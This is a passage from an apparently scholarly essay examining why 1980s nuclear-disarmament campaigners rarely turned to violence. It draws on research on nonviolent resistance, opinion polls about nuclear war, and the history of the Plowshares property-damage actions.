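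These figures are weaker evidence about the disarmament movement than people often assume. Nearly all the campaigns were trying to bring down a government, expel a foreign occupier or win independence. Stephan and Chenoweth deliberately left out major social and economic campaigns such as the American civil rights movement, and a campaign for a test ban or against one type of missile is different from both kinds. Some of the mechanisms still apply. The Freeze needed large numbers of people and a good reputation as much as any uprising did, although it was not trying to make the army disobey orders.

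The comparison also has weaknesses. Stephan and Chenoweth took the nonviolent campaigns from books about nonviolent resistance and checked them with experts, while most of the violent ones came from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They admit that governments may have crushed some peaceful campaigns so early that nobody recorded them, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it was. They also counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures, which puts long guerrilla wars at a disadvantage in the comparison. People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest has no chance, so violent campaigns may fail more often because they start in worse conditions. The paper controls for how democratic the government was and for several other factors, but it can't rule this out.

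Terrorism is also a closer comparison than war for someone thinking of shooting an official. Stephan and Chenoweth cite the political scientist Max Abrahms, who found that terrorist groups achieved their policy objectives only 7 per cent of the time.

Later work has narrowed the claim. When Chenoweth extended the count to 2019, nonviolent campaigns still did better than violent ones, but both had become less successful, and since 2010 only about a third of the nonviolent ones had succeeded. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 tended to go together with political liberalisation. Many campaigns that scholars call nonviolent included stone-throwing and street fights. This research still offers little support for killing, but it does suggest that a movement can win without being as disciplined as the Seabrook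 occupiers were.

None of this could have influenced the marchers of 1983, since Stephan and Chenoweth published 25 years later. The closest work available to them was by Gene Sharp, an American scholar who in 1973 described 198 methods of nonviolent action and defended them on practical grounds, without asking readers to become pacifists. The statistics can suggest that nonviolence was the more effective choice, but they can't show that the campaigners chose it by comparing its chances of success with those of violence.

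### When the missiles came anyway

If people stay peaceful because peaceful politics works, we would expect some of them to turn to violence when it stops working. The years from 1983 to 1985 come close to a test of this. In March 1983 West German voters elected a government that supported the missiles, although the Greens won their first seats in parliament. In June the British Labour Party, which had promised to remove nuclear weapons, lost badly. Enormous marches followed in the autumn, but the missiles began to arrive in both countries in November.

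Protesters became more willing to break the law. The novelist Heinrich Böll joined a blockade of the Pershing II base at Mutlangen, in southern Germany, in September 1983, and thousands of people sat in the same road over the next few years. In the Netherlands, where the government had delayed its decision on new missiles, campaigners collected about 3.75 million signatures in 1985, but the government accepted the missiles that November.

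The clearest test of the argument from targets took place in England. From 1984 the cruise missile launchers regularly left Greenham Common in convoys and drove along public roads to practise on Salisbury Plain. A network of local people called Cruisewatch followed them at night, telephoned ahead to warn others, and sometimes threw paint at the vehicles. The launchers were outside the protection of the base and the campaigners often knew where they were going, but nobody made an armed attack on them. The strategic explanation can account for this, because attacking an exercise convoy would have done the campaign more political harm than good. But it seems unlikely that the campaigners had considered explosives and rejected them.

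Some militants on the edges of the movement did use violence. In June 1983 they threw stones at Vice President George Bush's motorcade in Krefeld, while a much larger peace demonstration elsewhere in the city stayed peaceful. In October 1984 a small Belgian group, the Communist Combatant Cells, bombed the Belgian offices of Litton and other suppliers of military equipment. Its members were revolutionary communists who hoped to use the anger over the missiles, much as ETA had used Lemóniz, but the Belgian peace movement did not follow them.

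The defeat of 1983 is a weaker test of this view because it was not complete. The Dutch had not yet decided, the Greens had a platform in the Bundestag, and the superpowers resumed talks in March 1985, so campaigners could reasonably think the defeat was not final. Still, the movement had failed to achieve its main goal after years of effort, and no one in its mainstream concluded that it should start hurting people.

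At Lemóniz, by contrast, peaceful opponents had lost an important channel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Official of Spanish A-plant killed; Basques suspected* (1982) reported the day after Pascual's murder that the Spanish government had rejected the Basque authorities' call for a regional referendum on the plant. The killers could reach the plant's managers, the company could not easily replace them, and work stopped. Violence can therefore achieve something for people who oppose a dangerous technology, but it worked at Lemóniz, as far as it did, because the target was a single commercial project staffed by frightened civilians.

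A European disarmament campaigner who read about Lemóniz in 1982 could have wrongly concluded that violence would help their cause. The strategic explanation accounts well for why that conclusion was wrong, but less well for why almost nobody reached it, since most people who march against a missile never calculate what a murder would achieve. The calculation mattered most for the few who did consider using bombs, including the Litton bombers, who decided that bombing was worth it.

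## The view that most people who feared nuclear war never acted

The Litton bombers were unusual, but so was anyone who did much about nuclear war. Most people who feared it never went to a march or wrote to a politician. A sceptic could therefore say that the movement's restraint needs little explaining, and that no theory of pacifism or training is needed to explain why people who never took part were not violent. Few people firmly expected a nuclear war, only a small share of those who did expect one joined a protest, and killing for a political cause is rare in nearly every movement.

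### How many people expected a nuclear war

People's answers depended a great deal on the question. In a TIME poll near the end of Reagan's first year in office, 63 per cent of Americans saw a real chance that a nuclear war would break out somewhere in the world within five years. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear War Poll* (1981), published that November, asked 182 undergraduates, "Do you think there will be a nuclear war in your lifetime?", and 39 per cent said yes. Only about a fifth of those expected it within five years, or 8 per cent of everyone asked. Harvard students are not typical Americans, but much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since people can see a real chance of something they don't expect to happen.

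The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of Americans, in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). In Gallup's 1983 figures, about half the public thought a nuclear war within ten years was fairly or very unlikely, about a quarter thought it fairly likely, and the rest thought it very likely or had no opinion. When asked for a number, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two.

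Far more people doubted that they would survive a nuclear war. About 70 per cent rated their own chances as poor in 1983, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. *Public mood*, an analysis of opinion surveys written for the 1984 election, likewise reports that Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Some people described the end of humanity when interviewers asked what they pictured (one said there would be "nobody left"), but probably fewer people feared human extinction in Schell's sense than feared for themselves.

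Even these people seldom worried. Fiske points out that they were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear war, and that a patient with those odds would normally be very upset. When asked, they reported fear, and 77 per cent supported a freeze by both superpowers. But Fiske summarised their behaviour as "Most people do nothing." They did not join organisations, give money, write letters or sign petitions.

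Fear of nuclear war and protest against nuclear weapons did not rise and fall together. The political scientist John Mueller's *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* shows concern about war rising at the start of the Korean War in June 1950, and again when Chinese troops entered it, by which time the first campaign against the bomb had withered. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported growing concern about nuclear war among 1,017 adults that January, when the Freeze was past its peak. In a YouGov poll (2025), 46 per cent of Americans expected a nuclear war within the next ten years, yet no rally like the one in New York in 1982 has followed.

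### From sympathy to the street

The Netherlands had one of the strongest disarmament movements in Europe, but there too most sympathisers stayed at home. Klandermans and Oegema surveyed people before and after a mass demonstration against cruise missiles. In their sample, 74 per cent opposed the missiles and 4 per cent went to the demonstration, so about one opponent in eighteen took part.

They explained the drop by dividing participation into four steps. A person had to sympathise with the movement, hear from a recruiter, want to go, and have no obstacle such as illness or work. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, adds that the people who wanted to go hoped the march would push the Dutch government to do more against the arms race, though they did not think one march would stop the missiles. They usually knew someone else who was going.

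The same thing happened with the Dutch petition of 1985, which took only a moment to sign. Of the people who had said they would sign, 18.2 per cent changed their minds over the following months. Of the rest, 14.8 per cent still did not sign. In all, about three in ten intending signers did not sign, mostly people whose commitment was weak and whose friends gave them little encouragement. If so many people fail to sign a petition they agree with, it is unsurprising that hardly anyone does something dangerous and criminal.

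### Activists and survivalists

Some Americans did act on their fears, in very different ways. In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw published a comparison of anti-nuclear activists with survivalists, people who prepare for a nuclear war by building shelters, storing food and planning their families' escape. They asked both groups how likely a war was, whether anyone could prevent it, whether a person could survive it, and who was responsible for it. They also questioned a sample of people in Chicago, whose answers are the source of the one-in-two estimate.

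Both groups of activists thought about nuclear war a lot, but their beliefs were almost opposite. The table compares Tyler and McGraw's results with those of the other studies Fiske reviewed.

| | Ordinary citizens | Anti-nuclear activists | Survivalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people prevent a nuclear war? | Not people like them | Yes, by working together | No |
| Can a person survive one? | Probably not | No | Yes |
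| How likely is it? | Somewhat unlikely, or about even | More likely than others think, in some studies | Fairly likely |
| How much do they worry? | Seldom | More than others, in some studies | Little |

The survivalists blamed the danger on historical forces and thought they had little control over their lives. The anti-nuclear activists blamed governments, but thought citizens could and should put things right, and had a strong sense of control over their own lives. In Reason's *Don't Plan to Die* (1982), a survivalist explains how he came to disagree with people like Schell. After reading a technical book on nuclear explosions, he decided that the stories of human extinction "were not true". He thought an informed family that prepared was almost certain to survive.

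Tyler and McGraw compared people who were already activists or survivalists, so they could not tell whether the beliefs came before the behaviour. Joining a group can change what someone believes. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women. Many said they had joined because their convictions had changed, but for most of them the change came after they had met other members.

Neither set of beliefs gives much reason to kill anyone. Survivalists had no motive to attack a weapons official, because they did not think anyone could stop the war. Anti-nuclear activists thought large numbers of citizens could stop it by putting pressure on a government, which gave them a reason to recruit more people. A person planning an assassination has to hold the much stranger belief that a few people acting alone can prevent a war. Tyler and McGraw did not ask about violence, so this is an inference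 from what their activists believed.

### Psychic numbing or ordinary politics

Some psychologists doubted that the public was as calm as it seemed. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, many of whom had stopped feeling anything so that they could keep going among the dead and dying. He called this "psychic numbing". By the early 1980s he was arguing that people who had never seen a nuclear explosion were numb to the threat of one. Glendinning (1987) similarly argued that people pretend nuclear weapons are not a real danger and so do nothing about them in politics or in their own lives. If Lifton was right, numbness may have prevented violence as well as protest, since people who cannot feel a danger are unlikely to do anything desperate about it.

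Fiske doubted that most people were hiding a deep fear. The best evidence for hidden fear came from therapy patients, some of whom had chosen a therapist known to be a peace activist. She also suspected researchers of assuming that other people shared their preoccupations, a mistake psychologists call the false consensus effect. The theory also can't be disproved by a survey, because under it worried people are frightened and unworried people are so frightened that they have gone numb.

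In November 1983 ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest, to an enormous audience. If numbness was keeping people from acting, scenes of burned survivors and ruined towns should have moved some of them to act. Dozens of researchers looked for such an effect. After the film, people thought about nuclear war more often, were less likely to put it out of their minds, and were gloomier about food, shelter and their own survival. But their views on arms control did not change, and neither the White House nor Congress received many calls or letters. The people who did contact anti-nuclear groups mainly wanted information. Within several weeks, viewers were thinking about nuclear war no more than before. One film may not be enough to undo years of numbness, but the results fit Fiske's view better than Lifton's.

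Denial may still play some part. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, found that people's intention to act depended directly on how much they denied the danger and how much power they thought they had over political events. Fear was an unreliable motive because frightening people made women more active but men less active.

In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer describes a sense of reduced risk that may explain why activism declined after the test-ban treaty. That explanation does not fit the early 1980s, when most Americans expected to die if a nuclear war broke out but still did nothing.

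Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, argued that this inaction needed no special explanation, because most people pay little attention to politics and do little beyond voting, whatever the issue. Those who became active against nuclear weapons differed from the rest mainly in how often they thought about the subject and how much influence they believed they had. In her earlier review, she wrote that staying calm and inactive is "not irrational" if people are right that nothing they do will matter. She cautioned that nobody knew whether they were right.

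### Why a huge stake need not justify a drastic act

Fiske's point depends on distinguishing three beliefs: that a catastrophe is possible, that it is likely, and that one's own act could change its likelihood. Researchers have found that even the first two do not always occur together. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell uses a distinction that Diamond and Bachman drew from surveys of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students with "nuclear concern" often worried about the risk of war, while those with "nuclear despair" thought annihilation was likely. The two groups answered the surveys differently.

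A calculation shows why the third belief matters most to what a person does. Suppose a woman in 1983 expects to live another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours, and is sure that a nuclear war would kill her. Suppose also that joining a campaign would lower the chance of war by one in a billion (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). Her expected gain is 350,000 hours divided by a billion, or a little over one second of life. An evening at a meeting takes far longer than that. Her expected gain is the same whether she thinks the chance of war is one in ten or nine in ten, because joining lowers it by one in a billion either way.

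The answer changes if she cares about everyone. About 4.7 billion people were alive in 1983, so cutting the chance of a war that would kill them all by one in a billion saves 4.7 lives on average. That is a good reason to go to the meeting. It also looks like a reason to murder an official, if the murder would cut the risk by as much, because it would save more lives on average than it took.

But a murder could make war more likely. Let *a* be the chance that it prevents a war, *b* the chance that it causes one, and *N* the number of people a war would kill. The murder is certain to take one life, so the expected number of lives saved is (*a* − *b*) × *N* − 1. If *a* and *b* are both one in a billion, the result is −1, because the murder kills one person and leaves the chance of war unchanged. If *b* is instead two in a billion, the expected loss is 5.7 lives. She has a reason to kill only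 if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one in 4.7 billion, and nobody could have known that about an assassination during the Cold War. Counting future generations, as Schell did, makes *N* much larger but does not help her decide whether *a* or *b* is greater.

This reasoning restrains only people who are modest about their influence. Someone who is sure that a killing would cut the risk of war by one in a thousand, and would never increase it, will calculate that it saves 4.7 million lives. The calculation is therefore least able to stop overconfident people, who may also be the most likely to consider violence.

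### The people who did act

The economist Mancur Olson had already made a version of this argument, based on self-interest, about collective action in general. If one person's help hardly ever decides the outcome, and everyone enjoys the result anyway, a rational person leaves the work to others. Bert Klandermans thinks this may explain why so many people stay at home but does little to explain why others act. *Micromobilization* points to rewards that only participants get, above all the company of people they like and the feeling of doing right. These rewards favour peaceful protest. A person preparing a murder has to avoid friends and lie to them, and most people in that position would not feel they were doing right. The chapter also notes that some people value a goal so highly that they act whatever the chance of success, so believing they have little influence would not stop them.

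The rarity of political killing is a stronger argument for the sceptic. West Germany's Red Army Faction seldom had more than a few dozen people living underground in a country of about 60 million, or roughly one person in two million. At that rate, Wittner's five million demonstrators of autumn 1983 would have included two or three people willing to kill. If we would expect so few, their absence from the movement's mainstream is only weak evidence that pacifism, training or strategy prevented violence.

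This base rate is an average, though, and some movements far exceed it. At the West German rate, the Basque Country and Navarre, with fewer than three million people, would have produced one killer, perhaps two. ETA and its allies killed 340 people in seven years. Low rates elsewhere do not explain why one movement produces an armed wing and another does not. Marchers also differ from the general population. They care more, many have been politically active before, and they tend to move from safe activities to riskier ones as their commitment grows. After several years of blockades and arrests, a movement of millions might be expected to contain more than two or three people prepared to go further.

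An armed campaign also doesn't need many people. Although 96 per cent of the Dutch sample were inactive, a handful of the most committed members of the other 4 per cent could have built a bomb. The sceptic's argument reduces the number of people whose restraint needs explaining from millions to perhaps tens of thousands, but those people came closest to having a reason for violence. They thought about nuclear war every day, believed it could be prevented, and had friends who agreed with them. Many went to jail repeatedly, and a few, including the Plowshares activists, served years in prison. Neither doubt about the danger nor fear of punishment can explain why they hurt nobody.

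## Whether damaging weapons led to harming people: the Plowshares actions

Most disarmament campaigners never damaged anything, but the Plowshares activists did so deliberately for decades. Their record is the best available test of whether illegal property damage leads to violence. Explanations of the movement's restraint suggest different answers. If agreed rules kept protesters from hurting people, activists who dropped the rule against breaking things might in time drop others, as some of the Clamshell Alliance's moderates feared. But activists restrained mainly by pacifist conviction could keep hammering on missile parts all their lives without hurting anyone.

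Damaging property could lead to violence in several ways. People who have broken one taboo may find the next one easier to break. If smashing a missile part changes nothing, they may want to try something more extreme. Activists who act in secret and flee lose touch with friends who might object to violence. A guard may also find an activist holding a hammer, and a fight could follow.

### King of Prussia, September 1980

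The first Plowshares activists came from the Catholic Left, a loose network of priests, nuns and lay Catholics who had resisted the Vietnam War. Nepstad's *Moral Witness and Political Instrumentality in U.S. Peace Movements* traces their methods to raids on draft boards, the local offices that kept records of men liable for conscription. In October 1967, the priest Philip Berrigan and three others poured blood over draft files in Baltimore. The next May, he and eight others, including his brother Daniel, a Jesuit, took files from an office in nearby Catonsville and burned them with home-made napalm. By one estimate, activists carried out 53 such raids between 1968 and 1972.

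After the war Philip Berrigan and others founded Jonah House, a Baltimore community whose members lived in voluntary poverty, pooled what they had, and held retreats with similar communities along the East Coast. When someone pointed out that a General Electric plant near Philadelphia was making parts for nuclear warheads, the group had a target and people who trusted one another.

Preparing for a Plowshares action usually takes months. In the War Resisters League essays by Berrigan and Stephens and others, Daniel Berrigan recalled two main tasks. One was spiritual preparation, in which people prayed, admitted their fears and second thoughts, and considered what prison would do to their families and work. The other was to find symbols that would speak to the public without frightening or disgusting anyone, which excluded "mere destruction", whether by dustbin or by bomb. The eight chose the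 prophet Isaiah's vision of nations that "beat their swords into plowshares".

On 9 September 1980, Daniel Berrigan and the seven others walked into the plant with the morning shift. Common Dreams (2010) names six of them as the nun Anne Montgomery, the priest Carl Kabat, and the lay Catholics Elmer Maas, Molly Rush, Dean Hammer and John Schuchardt. The group showed forged employee passes and carried household hammers and baby bottles filled with their own blood. To their surprise, the room they wanted was unlocked. They hammered on two nose cones for the Mark 12A warhead and poured blood over blueprints and work orders. Then they knelt, recited the Lord's Prayer and sang hymns until the police arrested them. Their press statement accused General Electric of taking $3 million a day from the public.

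At the trial they argued that the weapons were illegal. The Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders had established that international law forbids mass killing, and the defendants said a first-strike warhead had no other use. The judge would not put American nuclear policy on trial. The jury convicted them of burglary, conspiracy and criminal mischief, and they received sentences between 18 months and ten years. Pennsylvania's higher courts then disagreed about whether the jury should have heard their justification. According to the University of St Andrews' *The Plowshares Movement*, the courts finally settled on the time the defendants had already served, slightly less than 18 months.

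### About a hundred actions

The eight had not expected to start a movement, but others copied them within months. At a shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, Peter DeMott noticed an empty security van with the keys inside and repeatedly rammed it into the rudder of a Trident submarine. The Coalition to Oppose the Arms Trade's *A History of Direct Disarmament Actions* also describes a 1987 action that used a hatchet and a saw to bring down three poles of a Wisconsin transmitter the Navy used to signal to submarines.

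Sources differ slightly on the number of Plowshares actions. Nepstad's later paper counts nearly 100 in the United States, Europe and Australia, while Common Dreams (2020) reports more than a hundred. The University of St Andrews counts about 101 by 2019, citing Laffin's *A History of the Plowshares Movement* (2019), a talk by a participant who has compiled chronologies of the actions. Nepstad found that the typical American participant received one to two years in prison.

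| Action | What the activists did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric, Pennsylvania, 1980 | Eight people hammered on two nose cones | Up to 10 years, later reduced to time served |
| Minuteman silo, Missouri, 1984 | Four people used a jackhammer on the silo lid | 8 to 18 years |
| British Aerospace, Lancashire, 1996 | Three women smashed parts of a Hawk jet | Acquitted, along with a supporter |
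| Minuteman silo, Colorado, 2002 | Three nuns hammered on the lid's tracks and the silo | 30 to 41 months |
| Y-12, Tennessee, 2012 | Three people hammered on the wall of a uranium store | 35 to 62 months, cut short after an appeal |
| Kings Bay, Georgia, 2018 | Seven people damaged a missile display and other objects at a submarine base | About 10 to 33 months |

The Missouri activists, two of whom received the eighteen-year terms, brought a compressor to power their jackhammer. The jackhammer was far more powerful than a household hammer, but the activists still waited for the police.

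One night, an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice and two men cut through several fences at Y-12, the complex in Oak Ridge where the United States processes uranium for its warheads. They reached the building that held the country's main store of highly enriched uranium, hung banners, splashed blood and chipped at the outer wall. A jury convicted them of sabotage and damaging property. An appeals court threw out the sabotage convictions in 2015, and the three were released after about two years in prison.

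The Kings Bay group entered the base on 4 April 2018, the fiftieth anniversary of Martin Luther King's murder, and left a banner reading "The Ultimate Logic of Trident: Omnicide". According to civilresistance.info's *Arthur Laffin*, a jury convicted all seven of trespass, conspiracy and two kinds of damage to government property. The Kings Bay action is the most recent well-known Plowshares action in the United States, though Plowshares veterans have continued related protests. Susan Crane, who had taken part in several earlier actions, went to prison in Germany in 2024 after protesting at an air base that holds American nuclear bombs.

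In more than forty years, no Plowshares action has killed anyone. The published histories do not report one that seriously injured anyone either.

### Why failure did not push them further

Nepstad (2004), in *Disciples and Dissenters*, argues that a group like this chooses its methods partly for their effect and partly because of its members' beliefs and moral commitments. Many Plowshares activists cite a letter that the monk Thomas Merton wrote to Jim Forest, a young Catholic who had joined a draft-board raid. Merton told him not to "depend on the hope of results" and to concentrate on whether the work was right. Carol Gilbert, one of the Colorado nuns, told the court she had known that "this little hammer wasn't going to stop the Minuteman missile". She wanted to be able to tell God that the missile was not there in her name.

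This attitude removes one of the main reasons to escalate. A campaigner who judges an action by its results has to consider stronger action when it fails. Judged by results, the Plowshares activists failed about a hundred times, but they kept doing much the same thing. Nepstad thinks this repetition hurt their influence. The raids on draft boards had shocked people, but the Plowshares activists' use of hammers and blood became routine, and letters about them in Catholic newspapers dwindled. A group intent on regaining attention might have tried something more frightening.

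But acting out of faith, whatever the results, is peaceful only if the faith itself forbids violence. Someone who believed that God wanted an official dead would not be put off by hearing that the murder would achieve nothing. The Catholic Left had learned from Dorothy Day's Catholic Worker movement, which had fed and housed the poor since the 1930s, that Christ's command to love one's enemies forbids war. To justify breaking things, the Berrigans turned to the story of Christ driving the moneychangers out of the Temple in Jerusalem. That story could also be used to justify force against people, since Christ drove out people as well as animals. The Berrigans took it to justify only damage to property because they were already committed to nonviolence.

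They also expected to be the ones who suffered. They used their own blood, and they treated prison as part of the protest. Times Higher Education's review of Nepstad's book describes a theology in which the cross stands for Jesus' resistance to the state, which executed him as a subversive. An activist who thinks like this succeeds by accepting punishment, and injuring a guard would spoil the act, however sure the activist was that the weapon was evil.

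Plowshares activists needed somewhere to go when they came out of prison. Their communities supported the families of members in jail, and many ran soup kitchens or shelters for the homeless. *Strategic Changes and Cultural Adaptations* (Nepstad and Vinthagen, 2008) reports that nearly 60 per cent of the American activists in Nepstad's survey had lived in a Catholic Worker community for at least a year, and about a third belonged, or had belonged, to a religious order. Like members of an underground cell, they lived with people who shared their views, but they returned home under their own names and did not have to hide from everyone else.

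Nepstad set out to explain how the movement chose its methods and survived for so long, not why its members never killed, so applying her work to that question is an inference. The inference is plausible because the same beliefs and communities that kept members hammering on weapons gave them little reason to do anything worse.

### Less religious branches in Sweden and Britain

If Catholic belief was necessary for this restraint, activists who dropped it should have behaved differently. Sweden is a useful comparison because few people there went to church. Per Herngren, a Swede on an exchange programme in the United States, joined seven others in 1984 in damaging a missile launcher at a factory in Florida. After the United States deported him a year later, he helped to start a movement at home. The Swedes stopped using blood, quoted Thoreau and Gandhi more than scripture, and opposed their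 country's arms exports.

The Swedish activists also cared much more about results. One of them, Hasse Leander, thought most would change their methods if they saw that the actions did not work. By the argument above, this should have made escalation more likely. But they prepared unusually openly. They invited anyone to join, told the police and the arms companies that an action was coming, without giving the date, and encouraged relatives to raise objections. When one activist's father threatened to call the police, the activist told him to go ahead, because the group had already contacted them.

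The Swedish movement collapsed around 2000, but nobody in it had turned to violence. Its summer camp had shrunk from 200 people in 1992 to 25 in 1995, as the organisers demanded longer stays and more willingness to break the law. A new membership organisation attracted 150 to 200 people, who argued over whether to negotiate with the arms manufacturer Bofors, who dominated the meetings, and how much time to spend on their own relationships. Some left for other causes, and some who had been to prison felt they had done their share. Nepstad and Vinthagen describe no quarrel about whether to hurt anyone. Vinthagen co-founded the Swedish movement and was a Plowshares activist for nearly 15 years, so he had a stake in its reputation, but he was also well placed to know about such a quarrel.

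In Britain, a few religious activists copied the Americans closely and managed four actions in a decade. Trident Ploughshares, which Angie Zelter and others launched in 1998 to oppose Britain's nuclear submarines, was mostly secular and much larger. Its founders wrote the rules before recruiting anyone and told newcomers that the structure was not open to debate. Members joined affinity groups and usually warned the police of their plans. By 2008 the movement claimed 2,240 arrests and 530 trials, many of them for blockades that ended in a fine of about £50. Trident Ploughshares is good evidence that a secular group can stay peaceful, but weaker evidence about whether damaging property leads to harming people, because its members seldom reached anything they could damage.

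The British activists who did the most damage had a more worldly justification. In 1996 three women broke into a British Aerospace factory and smashed a jet due for delivery to Indonesia, whose army had killed an enormous number of people in East Timor. They hired an experienced lawyer and left a video at the scene, knowing the police would seize it and the jury could then see it. The video set out their earlier, legal attempts to stop the sale. One of the women, Joanna Wilson, compared herself to someone who takes a gun from a man attacking a school, as had recently happened in Scotland. The jury acquitted all three and Zelter, whom prosecutors had charged with conspiracy.

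Wilson's comparison allows for hurting people. A bystander who disarms a gunman may have to injure him, and most people would excuse it. The women had accepted this reasoning, yet they attacked only the aircraft. So neither religion nor indifference to results was necessary for restraint. It is harder to tell whether a commitment to nonviolence was necessary, because every branch of the movement kept one, so there is no group that allowed force to compare them with.

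### The dispute among pacifists over breaking things

Many Catholics disliked these methods from the start. One Catholic journalist thought the draft-board raids had the features of "a regular terrorist strike". Merton first praised the Berrigans, but after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy in 1968 he said that the Catonsville raid had "frightened more than edified". When the eight entered the General Electric plant, the Philadelphia diocesan newspaper called it naïve, and perhaps immoral, to suggest that the United States should disarm alone. A reader wrote that such actions could make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. This objection would apply equally to a law that scrapped the same warheads, so it does not depend on whether damaging weapons is violent.

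In the War Resisters League essays, Kadd Stephens, an anarchist, argued that property is a human invention and cannot be a victim, so breaking it may be foolish but can't be violent. Defenders of the Plowshares actions made a similar point. In Religion Dispatches' *Two Wars and No Peace in Sight*, Nepstad recounts how the Catholic Left used to ask whether dismantling the gas chambers at Auschwitz would have been violent.

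Comparing nuclear warheads to gas chambers could also be used to justify killing, which pacifists reject. Prisoners at Auschwitz rose up in October 1944, wrecking a crematorium and killing several guards, and hardly anyone condemns them for either. A critic can ask why, if the comparison holds, it would be wrong to kill the people who guard warheads. The Plowshares activists could answer only by appealing to the separate belief that killing is always wrong.

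David McReynolds of the War Resisters League was never fully at ease with the Plowshares actions, partly because of their secrecy. He thought honesty was part of nonviolence and preferred to tell the police before breaking a law, though he admitted that his own group had once unfurled banners in Red Square without warning the Soviet authorities. He even disapproved of protesters who go limp, because an unfit policeman might have a heart attack lifting them. He also distrusted planning to break things. He could understand a person so angry that he threw a brick, but not one who brought a brick to a demonstration in case he became angry.

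Sachio Ko-Yin, who had served two and a half years for a Plowshares action at a missile silo, took nearly the opposite view, that damage was safer when people had planned it calmly. He wrote that children playing beside a Plowshares action would be "extremely safe", but that he would never want them in a riot, where someone could get hurt even if nobody intended it. Lelia Spears, the student whose father had asked about abortion clinics, worried about what onlookers would expect to happen next. She thought it helped that missile sites were remote, because few people were near enough to feel threatened, but activists in a city could not count on that.

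Most of these writers valued staying at the scene to explain the action and wait for arrest. An activist who does this can be persuaded or punished, unlike one who puts on a mask and runs. Waiting for arrest also deters anyone unwilling to go to prison, and it makes a hidden campaign of growing damage almost impossible because the police know who did it. Arsonists in the radical environmental movement chose to escape instead.

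Small groups could organise such actions carefully, but Joanne Sheehan, another contributor, thought that thousands of people could hammer on a nose cone and stay nonviolent only if they were well trained and ready for a brutal response. For this reason, organisers of mass protests often banned property damage even if they did not consider it violent.

### The danger to guards and activists

Activists who stay calm cannot control how other people react to them. Air Force troops took nearly an hour to reach the Colorado nuns, then surrounded the three women, aged between 54 and 67, at gunpoint. Some of the areas Plowshares activists enter have signs warning that guards may use deadly force. In Sweden a group used pig's blood, and the smell made the guard dogs tense and aggressive. At any of these places, a frightened guard could have shot an activist or another guard.

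Even a peaceful break-in can harm the people on duty. At Y-12, the first guard to reach Rice and her companions saw that they were no threat and treated them calmly, and he later lost his job.

A similar raid in Britain recently led to a serious injury. On 6 August 2024 members of Palestine Action, a group that attacks companies it accuses of arming Israel, broke into a factory near Bristol owned by the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. According to the prosecution, they used a prison van as a battering ram, then attacked drones and computers with crowbars and sledgehammers, causing about £1 million of damage (Biçer, *72 arrested at London protest supporting Palestine Action activists*, 2026). One of them, Samuel Corner, hit a police officer with a sledgehammer. The court convicted him of causing serious injury without intent and sentenced him to seven years and eight months (B.T., *Aktivister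 får fængselsstraffe efter indbrud på våbenfabrik i England*, 2026). Three others received up to five years for the damage.

These activists were protesting over Gaza and had no connection with the Plowshares movement, but they too entered an arms factory to break weapons with hammers, and a police officer was badly hurt. Corner's conviction shows that a person with a sledgehammer may use it on someone who tries to stop him, but it does not suggest that damaging property had gradually made him willing to attack people. Activists who have rehearsed putting down their tools and kneeling are less likely to do that, though the risk remains.

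### How much the record can prove

About a hundred Plowshares actions took place without a death, which limits how dangerous they can have been. If each had carried an independent 3 per cent chance of killing someone, the chance of a hundred passing without a death would have been 0.97 to the power of 100, or about one in twenty. The true risk was therefore probably below 3 per cent. But if it was 1 per cent, a hundred actions would pass without a death more than a third of the time. The record is strong evidence that property damage does not usually lead to killing, but only weak evidence that it never would.

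At least one person in this circle did consider using force against people. In 1971 prosecutors accused Philip Berrigan, the nun Elizabeth McAlister and several others of plotting to kidnap Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, and to blow up heating tunnels in Washington. The jury could not agree on the conspiracy charge, but letters that an informer had passed to the FBI showed that McAlister had suggested seizing Kissinger for about a week and then letting him go. Berrigan, who was in prison for the draft-board raids, warned that kidnapping could open the way to murder. Nobody attempted the kidnapping. McAlister, who married Berrigan, was one of the seven at Kings Bay in 2018.

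Helen Woodson, one of the two activists sentenced to eighteen years for the Missouri action, went further. In 1993, soon after leaving prison, she held up a bank in Illinois with a starting pistol and burned the money. She hurt no one, and she was protesting against money rather than carrying out a Plowshares action, but the bank staff could not have known that the gun was harmless.

These two cases fit the fear of escalation better than anything in the Plowshares actions. They are rare, though, and in the first the activists never went beyond the idea. Berrigan's warning shows restraint from within the movement, because he opposed the kidnapping by predicting where it would lead. He was already serving years in prison for destroying government files, but he still distinguished that from taking a man prisoner.

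The Plowshares activists' record of not harming people may partly reflect long prison sentences rather than restraint. Someone in prison cannot attack a weapons scientist, and the activists who took the greatest risks spent the most time there. But imprisonment cannot explain most of the record, since typical terms were short and many activists returned to the same kind of action after their release.

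The larger problem is that the activists were few, and most had passed through communities committed to nonviolence before they picked up a hammer. The Americans in particular invited only people they trusted. Anyone who wanted to hurt a guard had little reason to spend months in prayer and then wait for the police. The Litton bombers, who also meant to damage only property, planted explosives and left. The Plowshares record depended on who the activists were and how they acted, so it offers little reassurance about a movement that damages property without similar people or methods.

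## Whether creed or circumstances mattered more: evidence from other movements

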